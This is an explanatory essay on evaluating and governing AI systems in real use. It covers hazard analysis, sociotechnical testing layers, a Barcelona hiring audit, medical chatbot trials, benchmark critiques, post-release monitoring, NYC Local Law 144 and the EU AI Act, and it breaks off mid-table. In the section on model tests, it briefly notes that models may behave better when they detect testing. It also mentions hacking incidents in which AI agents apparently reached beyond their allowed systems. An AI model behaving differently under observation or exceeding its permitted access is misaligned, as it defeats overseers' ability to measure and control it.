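No study has yet shown that AI systems analysed with STPA cause less harm than others. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that to measure a method's effectiveness, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime. They usually compare methods with one another instead. The sepsis and insulin systems were still at the research stage when Rismani, Dobbe and Moon examined them, so there was no record of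 use to compare with the predicted hazards.

The nearest thing to evidence about outcomes comes from Google, which used STPA to examine the reliability of one of its services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and it already had a strong commercial reason to improve reliability.

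Companies may have less reason to act on hazards that mainly affect other people. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 machine-learning practitioners about their work on social and ethical risks. The researchers also gave them a short introduction to STPA and FMEA. Some practitioners said that their companies' ethics reviews were optional, or that the people who assessed a system had no power to change it. One research scientist expected a product team to say that fixing such a risk was a nice idea, but "it doesn't align with how I'm being measured".

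## Testing the system in use as well as the model

Somebody has to check the predictions that a hazard analysis produces. In the Dutch sepsis case, one prediction was that physicians might wait too long whenever the model raised no alarm. Running the model on old records cannot show whether they would, because the physicians are not part of the test.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts tests into three layers by how much of the system's surroundings they include. Its main example is a chatbot that might spread misinformation.

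| Layer | A question to ask | A method for answering it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the chatbot state something false? | A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the false statements? | An experiment in which people use the chatbot |
| Systemic impact | Does wide use of the chatbot change what the public knows or trusts? | A staged release, in which some places get the chatbot before others |

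How many people a chatbot misleads depends on how often it makes things up, how many people rely on it, and whether they know to check its answers. A chatbot that seldom makes things up may still mislead many people if a whole profession relies on it. Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the three layers by importance, and testers can work on all of them at once.

At every layer, the tester has to turn a vague harm into something countable, which is easy to get wrong. One test for harmful stereotypes measured how strongly a language model linked certain pairs of words, but some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

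### What researchers have been measuring

Most evaluation has focused on the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness, privacy and transparency from 257 computing papers, most published between 2017 and August 2023. For each measure, it records the part of the system examined, what was measured there, the hazard a bad result would indicate and the harm that could follow.

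They found that 57.3 per cent of the measures covered the model and 42.6 per cent its outputs. Only 25.4 per cent covered how users interact with the outputs, and 16.2 per cent covered the data. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one measure can cover several parts. Few measures covered the whole system, and most of those dealt with energy use and emissions.

The balance varies considerably by subject. Among the fairness measures, 87.5 per cent focused on the model or its outputs, while 96.4 per cent of the trust measures focused on users.

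Three researchers recorded which part of the system each measure examined. Two researchers separately coded the first 100 measures for hazards and harms, then compared their decisions. One of the two, the lead author, coded most of the rest and consulted the other where necessary, so the links to hazards and harms depend quite heavily on one person's judgement. The review also counts measures researchers have proposed, and developers may use a few of them constantly and the others never.

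Two of its other findings are more worrying than the shares: only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced. These findings leave open whether the measurements are misleading. To find out, researchers have to compare model-level and system-level results for the same system, and a few have now tried.

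### A job-matching service in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

The audit divides the agency's work into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency gives it to one analyst, who turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a ranked list of profiles. The analyst reads the profiles and chooses a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and hires someone.

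TalentClue lets the analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency does not record whether they use these filters, which keywords they use, or why they exclude candidates.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, so they were about 93 per cent as likely as men to be hired. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. American regulators treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of possible discrimination, though Spanish law has no such figure. An audit that checked only hiring would have passed the system, but the results for shortlists were less reassuring.

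| Group of entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 76% |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 103% |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 79% |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 78% |

For every 1,000 entries for full-time jobs, about 119 men reached a shortlist but only 90 women. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum pay than those it matched men to. Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that such a complete absence may come from how the data was prepared.

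The overall hiring figure is not a test of the model, because it reflects all seven stages, including the employers' choices. Galdón-Clavell nevertheless presents it as what a model-only audit would have found, and treats its contrast with the shortlists as the audit's central result. To test the platform, an auditor would have to submit pairs of profiles that differed only in gender and compare their rankings. TalentClue's maker did not disclose how it ranks candidates or whether it had tested the rankings for fairness. The gap between 93 and 76 per cent is therefore between a coarse measurement and a finer one, and a model-centred tester might have found much of it by separating full-time from part-time jobs.

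Comparing the candidates matched to a vacancy with those on the shortlist gives better evidence about the human stages. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of matched candidates but 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the remaining 15. A test of the platform's rankings would not have covered anything that happened after the match.

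The audit cannot establish why women's share fell, because the data did not include candidates' skills, qualifications or experience. Almost a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. Many entries must also have had no recorded salary, because men's shortlisting rate was 11.89 per cent overall but below 9.5 per cent in every pay band. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm that stands to gain if its clients want broader audits.

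Repeating the measurement over time revealed that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although there is no record of anyone retraining a model or trying to fix the problem. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent, which alone would have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points. The data do not show what caused the rest of the reduction.

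### Medical advice with and without the patient

The clearest comparison of a model on its own with the same model in use comes from an experiment in Britain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults descriptions of medical problems. They asked what might be wrong, and what the patient should do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

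The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows whether the correct conditions carried through from the model to the participant's final answer.

| Point at which researchers checked | Share with at least one relevant condition |
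|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model's suggestions in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop suggests that the models did not get the information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message described only part of the problem. The second drop occurred because participants often did not pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

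The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without an assigned chatbot as for those with one. If a third of those with a chatbot named one, for example, about 47 per cent of the others would have.

The contrast was much weaker for the choice of action. The models alone were right 56.3 per cent of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better or worse than the control group. Testing only the models would already have given a developer a reason to hesitate.

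Tests without human users did not predict these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. When another language model played the patient, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. This matters because developers increasingly use simulated users to avoid the expense of recruiting people.

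The participants imagined their symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. But the old models already found a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases, so medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. To close the gap, a newer model would have to ask about details the patient had left out and make the important possibility hard to overlook. Newer models may well do this better, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

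#### When the users have medical training

The user's knowledge also makes a difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. For one rare disease, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model got the answer and none of the others did. People can make good use of a model's abilities, and these students probably did so because they knew which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

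A correct suggestion helps a patient only if it changes what happens to them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The model reviewed clinical officers' notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the model, and the officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

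A panel of experts examined 1,000 of the model's outputs and rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers who had the model also wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of patients whose officers did not have it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, with a margin of error from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The model may therefore have helped patients a little, but the result was too uncertain to show whether it did.

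The officers' response to the advice may be one reason the effect was not larger. They followed it fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases and ignored it in 232, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that a patient's recovery depends on much besides the consultation.

### Whether a model's test results can support claims about its use

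*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) argues more generally that a test of a model does not on its own justify a claim that a product built on the model is aligned. Researchers use "aligned" to mean, roughly, that an AI behaves as people intend.

Suppose two clinics use the same model. One passes each patient's question straight to it, while the other adds software that makes the model ask about current medicines and allergies before it answers. A patient who asks about mixing two drugs will get a quick reply in the first clinic and a request for more information in the second. A test of the model alone would still give both clinics the same score. Vishwarupe and colleagues write this as B = f(M, S, C). Behaviour (B) depends on the model (M), the "scaffolding" of instructions, memory and tools around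 it (S), and the context (C), which includes the users and whoever oversees them, so working out B requires knowing all three.

They then examined what 16 well-known benchmarks measure. Two trained coders gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points for each of eight properties:

- asking for clarification of a vague request
- letting the user steer how the model reaches an answer
- helping the user check the answer
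- keeping track of a long conversation
- building a shared understanding with the user
- sharing the work of correcting mistakes
- adapting to a particular user
- working under realistic rules and oversight

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. None of the 16 benchmarks got any points for helping the user check an answer, and only one got a point for steering. The highest total, 8 out of 16, went to τ-bench, a test of agents that serve customers under a company's rules, and Common Ground, a test of joint problem-solving. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, got 0.

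Using real conversations did not necessarily help. WildBench selected its tasks from more than a million of them, but it scores only one response to each task and got 2 points.

A benchmark can score 0 on a property and still be good. TruthfulQA, for example, was never meant to test steering. The eight properties come mostly from research on how people interact with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a specialist in misuse would have drawn up a different list. But no benchmark scored any points for checking answers, which is hard to explain by selection alone. That gap is also relevant to the British experiment, where people struggled to recognise the right suggestion.

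#### Testing the argument

The logic is sound, but it establishes less than the title might suggest. If behaviour depends on the model, the scaffolding and the context, then of course the model alone doesn't determine it. Only experiments can show how much the scaffolding and the context change the result, which is the important question.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small study of this kind. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received rated, again from 0 to 2, how well each answer helped the user check it. The table gives the averages for the 12 questions that left out something important.

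| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to state uncertainty, assumptions and ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The instructions greatly improved Claude's score and made no difference to GPT-4o's. Llama seemed to get worse, but with so few questions the differences between its four averages could be due to chance. A developer could not have predicted Claude's improvement from its score without the instructions, or from the other two models' results, which is good evidence for testing a model together with its instructions.

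It is much weaker evidence about real-world use. No users took part, and the coders rated only three of the eight properties. Context, the C in the formula, hardly varied. The British medical experiment supports the argument better because it varied whether real people were involved.

The paper's own data fits poorly with its claim that evidence from a lower level gives only an upper bound on what to expect at a higher one. If that were true, a product could be worse than its model's score but not better. Claude's rise from 0.42 to 2.00 is a counterexample, as is any safety filter that catches a model's mistakes.

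Model-level results sometimes hold up in use. Google's eye-screening model was about as accurate in Thai clinics as in the laboratory, though the clinics had other problems with it. This is probably because a photograph goes straight into the model, while someone with a headache has to decide what to tell a chatbot and what to believe. A model's score is less informative about the outcome when people have to do more to get there.

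Supporters of model-centred testing can reply that products differ too much for tests of whole systems ever to allow a fair comparison between laboratories. To address this, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that laboratories agree on a few standard sets of instructions and test every model with each. Another objection is that companies already monitor their products in use. They mostly do this through clicks, completed tasks and returning customers. These measures indicate whether the product is meeting the company's goals, but a user who wrongly believes an answer may still come back the next day.

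The paper's most practical suggestion is that anyone who claims a model is aligned should state which instructions, tools and users the evidence covers, and write "not measured" for the rest.

### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, an organisation can have experts grade a random sample of its outputs. It can also compare predictions with later events, break results down by group, log when staff overrule the software, and collect complaints. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating this work as a statistical problem. The organisation sets a limit, such as an error rate of 5 per cent, and keeps estimating the risk that the system has exceeded it.

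Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs in a month and find 14 errors, or 7 per cent. This apparent breach could be due to chance, because even if the true error rate were exactly 5 per cent, 14 or more errors would turn up in about one month in eight. If the reviewers had checked 800 outputs and found 56 errors, also 7 per cent, the probability of finding that many by chance would be below 1 per cent, and they could be fairly confident of a real problem.

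Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A rule that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of months has a 46 per cent chance of raising at least one in a year, and checking each group of users separately increases that chance. An organisation that ignores this will waste time on false alarms and may stop investigating alarms.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers can recognise an error, but often they cannot yet. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people have to agree on what counts as a violation, which is harder for safety than for a defined fairness measure. People must also decide which uses to include. Teachers and programmers may use the same model for such different work that an average across both groups would not describe either one accurately.

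People also differ in how much access they have to a system. A company's own staff can inspect everything, while outside researchers can usually only send inputs and read outputs. Users see failures that neither group thought to test for, but only one at a time.

#### When reports to regulators stand in for evaluation

The law already requires companies to report some monitoring data, but using these data to rank companies is risky. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why, using the example of self-driving cars. California has required companies that test such cars to report "disengagements", times when the automated driving stopped and a human took over. A national regulator collects crash reports.

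If one company has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million, the first has more crashes but a lower crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5. The national crash reports do not adjust for miles driven. Even adjusted rates would mislead if the first company kept to wide suburban roads and the second drove in a city centre at night.

Differences in how companies gather information can distort the comparison further. A company whose cars carry better sensors may learn of minor crashes that another would miss, and several reports may describe the same crash. The number of disengagements is also a poor measure of danger, because a cautious human will take over earlier and more often. California's motor vehicle department has said that its reports are not meant for comparing companies.

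A better study compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. It needed Waymo's own mileage records, and Lin and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result. They would still let operators take part, since outsiders often could not do the work at all, but they want operators to publish their definitions and methods so that others can repeat the analysis. They also suggest an "evaluation contract" that sets out the claim, the outcome, the amount of use, the conditions and the comparison before anyone interprets the data. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that such contracts lead to better evaluations.

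### What model tests do better

Model tests can reveal dangers before anyone is exposed to the system. If a chatbot gives accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, its developer needs to know before release, and testing it on the public to find out would be indefensible. Weidinger and colleagues regard capability tests as early indicators of possible harm, though not as measurements of it.

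A tester can also change one condition and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's investigators did this when they replayed the 2026 hacking incidents with and without a reminder to leave other systems alone. In a working hospital, a new instruction tends to coincide with new staff, different patients and a busier season, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

Model tests are the best way to compare versions of a model. A developer can put the same thousand questions to the old and new versions in an afternoon and see which answers got worse. Field data from before and after an update would mix the effect of the update with the effects of everything else that changed.

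Testing a model on written cases has the greatest advantage over a trial when failures are rare and serious. If a failure has not occurred in n cases, a standard rule of thumb, right 95 per cent of the time, puts its true rate at no more than about 3 ÷ n. The Kenyan trial's reviewers found no serious harm caused by the model among 4,693 patients, but the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 1,560. A tester worried about fatal doses can instead write 500 cases designed to lead the model to recommend one.

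A bad result in a model test is more informative than a good one, because a bad result shows that the model can do something dangerous, while a good one may only mean that the testers didn't ask the right question. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can therefore underestimate risk, particularly for the most capable models. The paper makes this point as part of a case for independent certification of AI, but the point does not depend on accepting that proposal.

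### How field tests go wrong

*Confounding* means that something other than the system differs between the groups and affects the result. This can easily happen even in a randomised study. In the Kenyan trial, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients whose officers had the model but only 9 per cent of the others. If a clinic like that had unusually sick patients, the model would look worse than it was. Such imbalances are why the unadjusted failure rates slightly favoured working without the model, while the adjusted odds favoured working with it. The Barcelona audit had no random assignment and no information about qualifications, so it could adjust for far less.

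A study's design is also hard to maintain in a real workplace. The Kenyan researchers assigned the model by officer rather than by patient, because an officer who used it with only some patients would probably apply its lessons to the others. But patients sometimes saw more than one officer. A configuration error also briefly gave the model to some officers who were supposed to work without it, and the researchers left 254 consultations out of the main analysis because it was unclear which group they belonged to.

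Restricted access can prevent a field test from answering its main question. In Barcelona, for example, the auditor could not tell whether the women lost places because of the platform, the analysts or the candidates who had registered. The agency could not have resolved this, because it had never seen the vendor's ranking method either.

The size and expense of a field test limit what it can detect. The Kenyan model cost about four US cents per patient to run, but finding out whether it worked took nearly 10,000 patients, two weeks of follow-up and panels of experts. To detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions, the trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend it. A single hospital could hardly run a larger trial, and it would still have to work out whether a result from Nairobi applied to its own patients.

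Results also arrive late. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025 and its results appeared in June 2026. The British experiment came out in February 2026, about two years after the release of the models it tested. The Barcelona data were almost four years old when the audit appeared. A company can't wait this long for evidence before releasing each update, so it has to rely on model tests and small user studies at first, then use larger field studies to check whether those earlier tests were any good.

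Organisations can shorten the delay by deciding before release what they will need to know. Lin and colleagues recommend this because information that nobody collects at the time is often impossible to recover. Barcelona Activa, for example, has no way of finding out which search terms its analysts used in 2019, although it could start recording them now.

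## Making someone answer for the system

The Barcelona audit found that women reached fewer shortlists for full-time jobs than men did, but the finding alone did not oblige the agency, the platform's maker or any employer to change anything. A finding creates an obligation only if someone has to answer for it and a forum can demand that answer. Lawmakers have tried to arrange this with impact assessments, compulsory audits and separate duties for the companies that build a system and those that use it.

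### Impacts that stand in for harms

An impact assessment compares what a project does, or probably will do, with what would happen without it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) looked at how these assessments work in fields such as environmental protection and human rights. They concluded that people construct an "impact", rather than simply observe it, by agreeing on something measurable to stand in for a harm. Before a factory opens, for example, assessors estimate how much it will pollute the river, but they don't measure the harms that might result, such as a sick child or inedible crops.

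Harms vary with each person's circumstances, so regulators and companies construct a measure from something they can both count. But the measure can differ greatly from the harm itself. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and software passes 100 of the men and 85 of the women to the next round. The women's rate is 85 per cent of the men's, which is above the 80 per cent threshold that American regulators use, so the impact looks acceptable. Yet 15 more women would have gone through at the men's rate, and the figures leave out any woman who never saw the advert.

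Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment creates accountability only if the assessors submit it, including their methods, to a forum that can order changes or provide a remedy. Many assessments don't meet this condition. For example, a company may commission a study of its effect on human rights and then decide which findings to act on, acting as its own forum. Defenders of these studies reply that the public can boycott the company, and Bovens would count bad publicity as a consequence, but the public can react only to what it finds out.

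The forum also needs oversight. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that a regulator that depends on companies to describe their own systems gradually adopts the companies' priorities. They want the public to be able to challenge the regulator in court, as Americans can when an agency accepts a poor environmental assessment. People harmed by algorithms find it harder to bring such challenges. Robert Williams, whom the Detroit police falsely arrested after using face recognition, could sue because he had been harmed himself, but American law gave him no way to challenge biased training data on behalf of everyone it might affect.

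A right to sue gives people outside the regulator a reason to read assessments, but it doesn't guarantee that the assessments will be good. Environmental statements have often served to justify projects anyway.

### The ten components of an assessment

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* identifies ten components that all existing kinds of impact assessment share. The table lists each component as a question, with the answer for New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

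| Component | Question | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Who has the authority to require an assessment? | The city council |
| Actors and forum | Who answers to whom? | Employers answer to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment? | An employer's use of software that the law covers |
| Time frame | When does it take place? | Every year |
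| Public access | Who can read the results? | Anyone, on the employer's website |
| Public consultation | Who else has a say? | The law requires no consultation |
| Method | How do assessors reach a result? | They compare the rates at which groups pass, or score well |
| Assessors | Who does the work? | An independent auditor whom the employer hires |
| Impact | What do they measure? | Ratios between groups, by sex and by race or ethnicity |
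| Harms and redress | What follows from a bad result? | The law sets no pass mark and gives candidates no right to sue |

Data & Society doesn't recommend a single way to arrange the components, because what suits one field may not suit another. It also warns against measuring only errors. Inaccurate face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person, but a perfectly accurate version could still frighten people away from a protest.

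The list helps identify what a law leaves out, and the last row shows a large gap in New York's law. But the list does not rank the components, and much of the law's trouble came from the catalysing event, which looks like one of the more routine entries.

### How employers' discretion weakened Local Law 144

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for evidence of compliance by 391 employers, as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with the notice that is supposed to tell candidates about the software. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

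These figures suggest mass disobedience, but nobody can tell whether that explains them, because the law applies only to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a CV 30 per cent each, is therefore covered. If the employer changes the weights to 33 per cent for the score, 33 for the interview and 34 for the CV, and never uses the score to overrule other conclusions, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same and its influence has barely changed.

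Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the law includes no formal way to challenge their decision. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might be breaking the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law, a problem the study calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

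Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A low ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected candidate bring a discrimination case. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, and possibly most, tools on the market score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

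Selective publication can badly distort the record. Suppose 100 employers use covered software, and half of them have a ratio below 0.8. If 10 of the 50 with good results publish their audits, but only one of the 50 with bad results does, the public will see 11 audits with a failure rate of about 9 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

The study was done only a few months after the law took effect, and its sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only after someone applied. One employer said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that the counts do not show.

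#### What official reviewers found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found a different weakness, calling the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's helpline misdirected 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about hiring software, so these never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

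Discretion over scope cannot explain that difference, because these employers had published documents that could be checked. The forum had those documents and could impose fines, but it did not use its own review procedure or consult the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff should help the department read audits properly, but will not settle which tools need an audit.

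*Null Compliance* proposes that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. Employers would also have to send their audits to one public collection. The drawback is that relying less on the software, which some lawmakers might want to encourage, would no longer exempt an employer from the law. The proposal still seems better than the present rule, because an outsider can see whether software produces a ranking but not how much a recruiter relies on it.

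### Internal audits and traceable records

Outside auditors have trouble even when the law clearly applies. Most employers rent their hiring software, so they and the auditors they hire usually can't examine its training data or inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

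A company's own staff can see much more of a system than outsiders can. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out five stages for an internal audit before release. The auditors first set the scope by considering the product's purpose and the company's ethical principles. They then map the people who build the system and those it may affect, collect documents such as model cards, and test the system. Finally, they weigh the risks and agree on a plan to reduce them.

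An internal audit can stop a harmful product from reaching anyone, which no outside audit of a finished product can do. But the auditors work for the company that made the product, and the company decides what to publish and whether to follow their advice, so it is again its own forum. The audit also happens before customers use the system in ways the auditors did not expect.

Whoever conducts the audit needs good records. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues that people can answer for a system only if they have kept records of how it was made and how it operated. He later developed this into a principle of *traceability*, under which the records should also explain what the system was for and why it behaves as it does.

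The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why a log of events is not enough. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, the software tried to store a number in a format too small for it. The main and backup copies were running the same calculation, so both failed. The guidance software then treated the resulting bad data as a change of course, and its attempt to correct course tore the rocket apart. A log could record all this, but it could not show that the calculation was useful only on the ground, or that engineers had left it running after lift-off in case of a brief delay to the launch. An inquiry found that they had not fully analysed that decision.

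Traceability does not provide a forum that has to read the records and act on them. Companies also have a reason not to keep such records, because they can be liable for ignoring a danger they knew about. Metcalf and colleagues compare them to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking. A legal duty to investigate and keep records reduces the advantage of not knowing.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

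The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes such duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that filters or evaluates job candidates. It distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. The table gives their main duties.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, and tell workers if the system will affect them |
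| During use | Collect and analyse evidence of how the system performs throughout its life | Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents to the authorities | Suspend use where necessary, and inform the provider and the authorities |

The provider must also check that its system meets the Act's requirements, and for hiring software it does this without an outside inspector. National authorities can demand the documents afterwards, and a company that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). People can complain to these authorities, so the Act has a forum with real power, provided the authorities have the staff to use it.

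Public bodies, banks that score people's creditworthiness, and some insurers must carry out an impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain, and then notify the authority of the results. The Act does not require them to consult the people affected, a gap it shares with New York's law.

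Monitoring after sale depends on cooperation, because a vendor cannot see what happens in an employer's office unless the employer sends information back. This is another example of the accountability horizon. The Act also requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt.

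#### When a customer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer could do the last of these by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider then generally has to hand over information to the deployer, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

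The rule is sensible because the company that made the chatbot could not have tested it for a job the company did not know about. But a small employer may not realise that it has taken on a manufacturer's duties by giving a chatbot a few instructions.

The Act also has an exemption somewhat like New York's. A provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the full requirements because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the provider has to document its reasons, and the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Software that evaluates candidates' personal characteristics would usually count as profiling, so a hiring vendor has much less room to claim the exemption than an employer in New York.

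The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring software and other listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. If the later date applies, a customer that wants the protection sooner will have to write the duties into its contracts.

### One hiring tool and three ways to use it

The Act's provider and deployer roles leave a good deal unsettled, as one audit shows. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) describe their part in auditing a hiring tool that a municipality was considering. The vendor was the provider and the municipality was the deployer. Within the municipality, recruiters would use the tool, but the manager with the vacancy would formally make the appointment.

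The researchers drew diagrams of the tool and of the municipality's existing hiring process, showing what information was available at each decision and who was responsible for it. They relied on documents, a demonstration and 14 interviews. The tool interviews candidates by text chat. A separate component scores each answer, combines the scores and ranks the candidates. Outside human assessors sometimes do the scoring.

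The vendor's own tests had found no detectable gender or ethnic bias in its most-used scoring models. This was plausible because each model receives only one translated answer from the candidate. But the human assessors read the whole interview, so they could pick up many more clues to a candidate's background. The recruiter's screen did not show whether a score came from a person or a model, and recruiters could not change the scores. Testing the models would not have revealed any of these problems.

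Brännström and colleagues then combined the two diagrams to compare three ways of using the tool for jobs with many applicants.

| Use of the tool | What recruiters would have to go on | Who would really decide |
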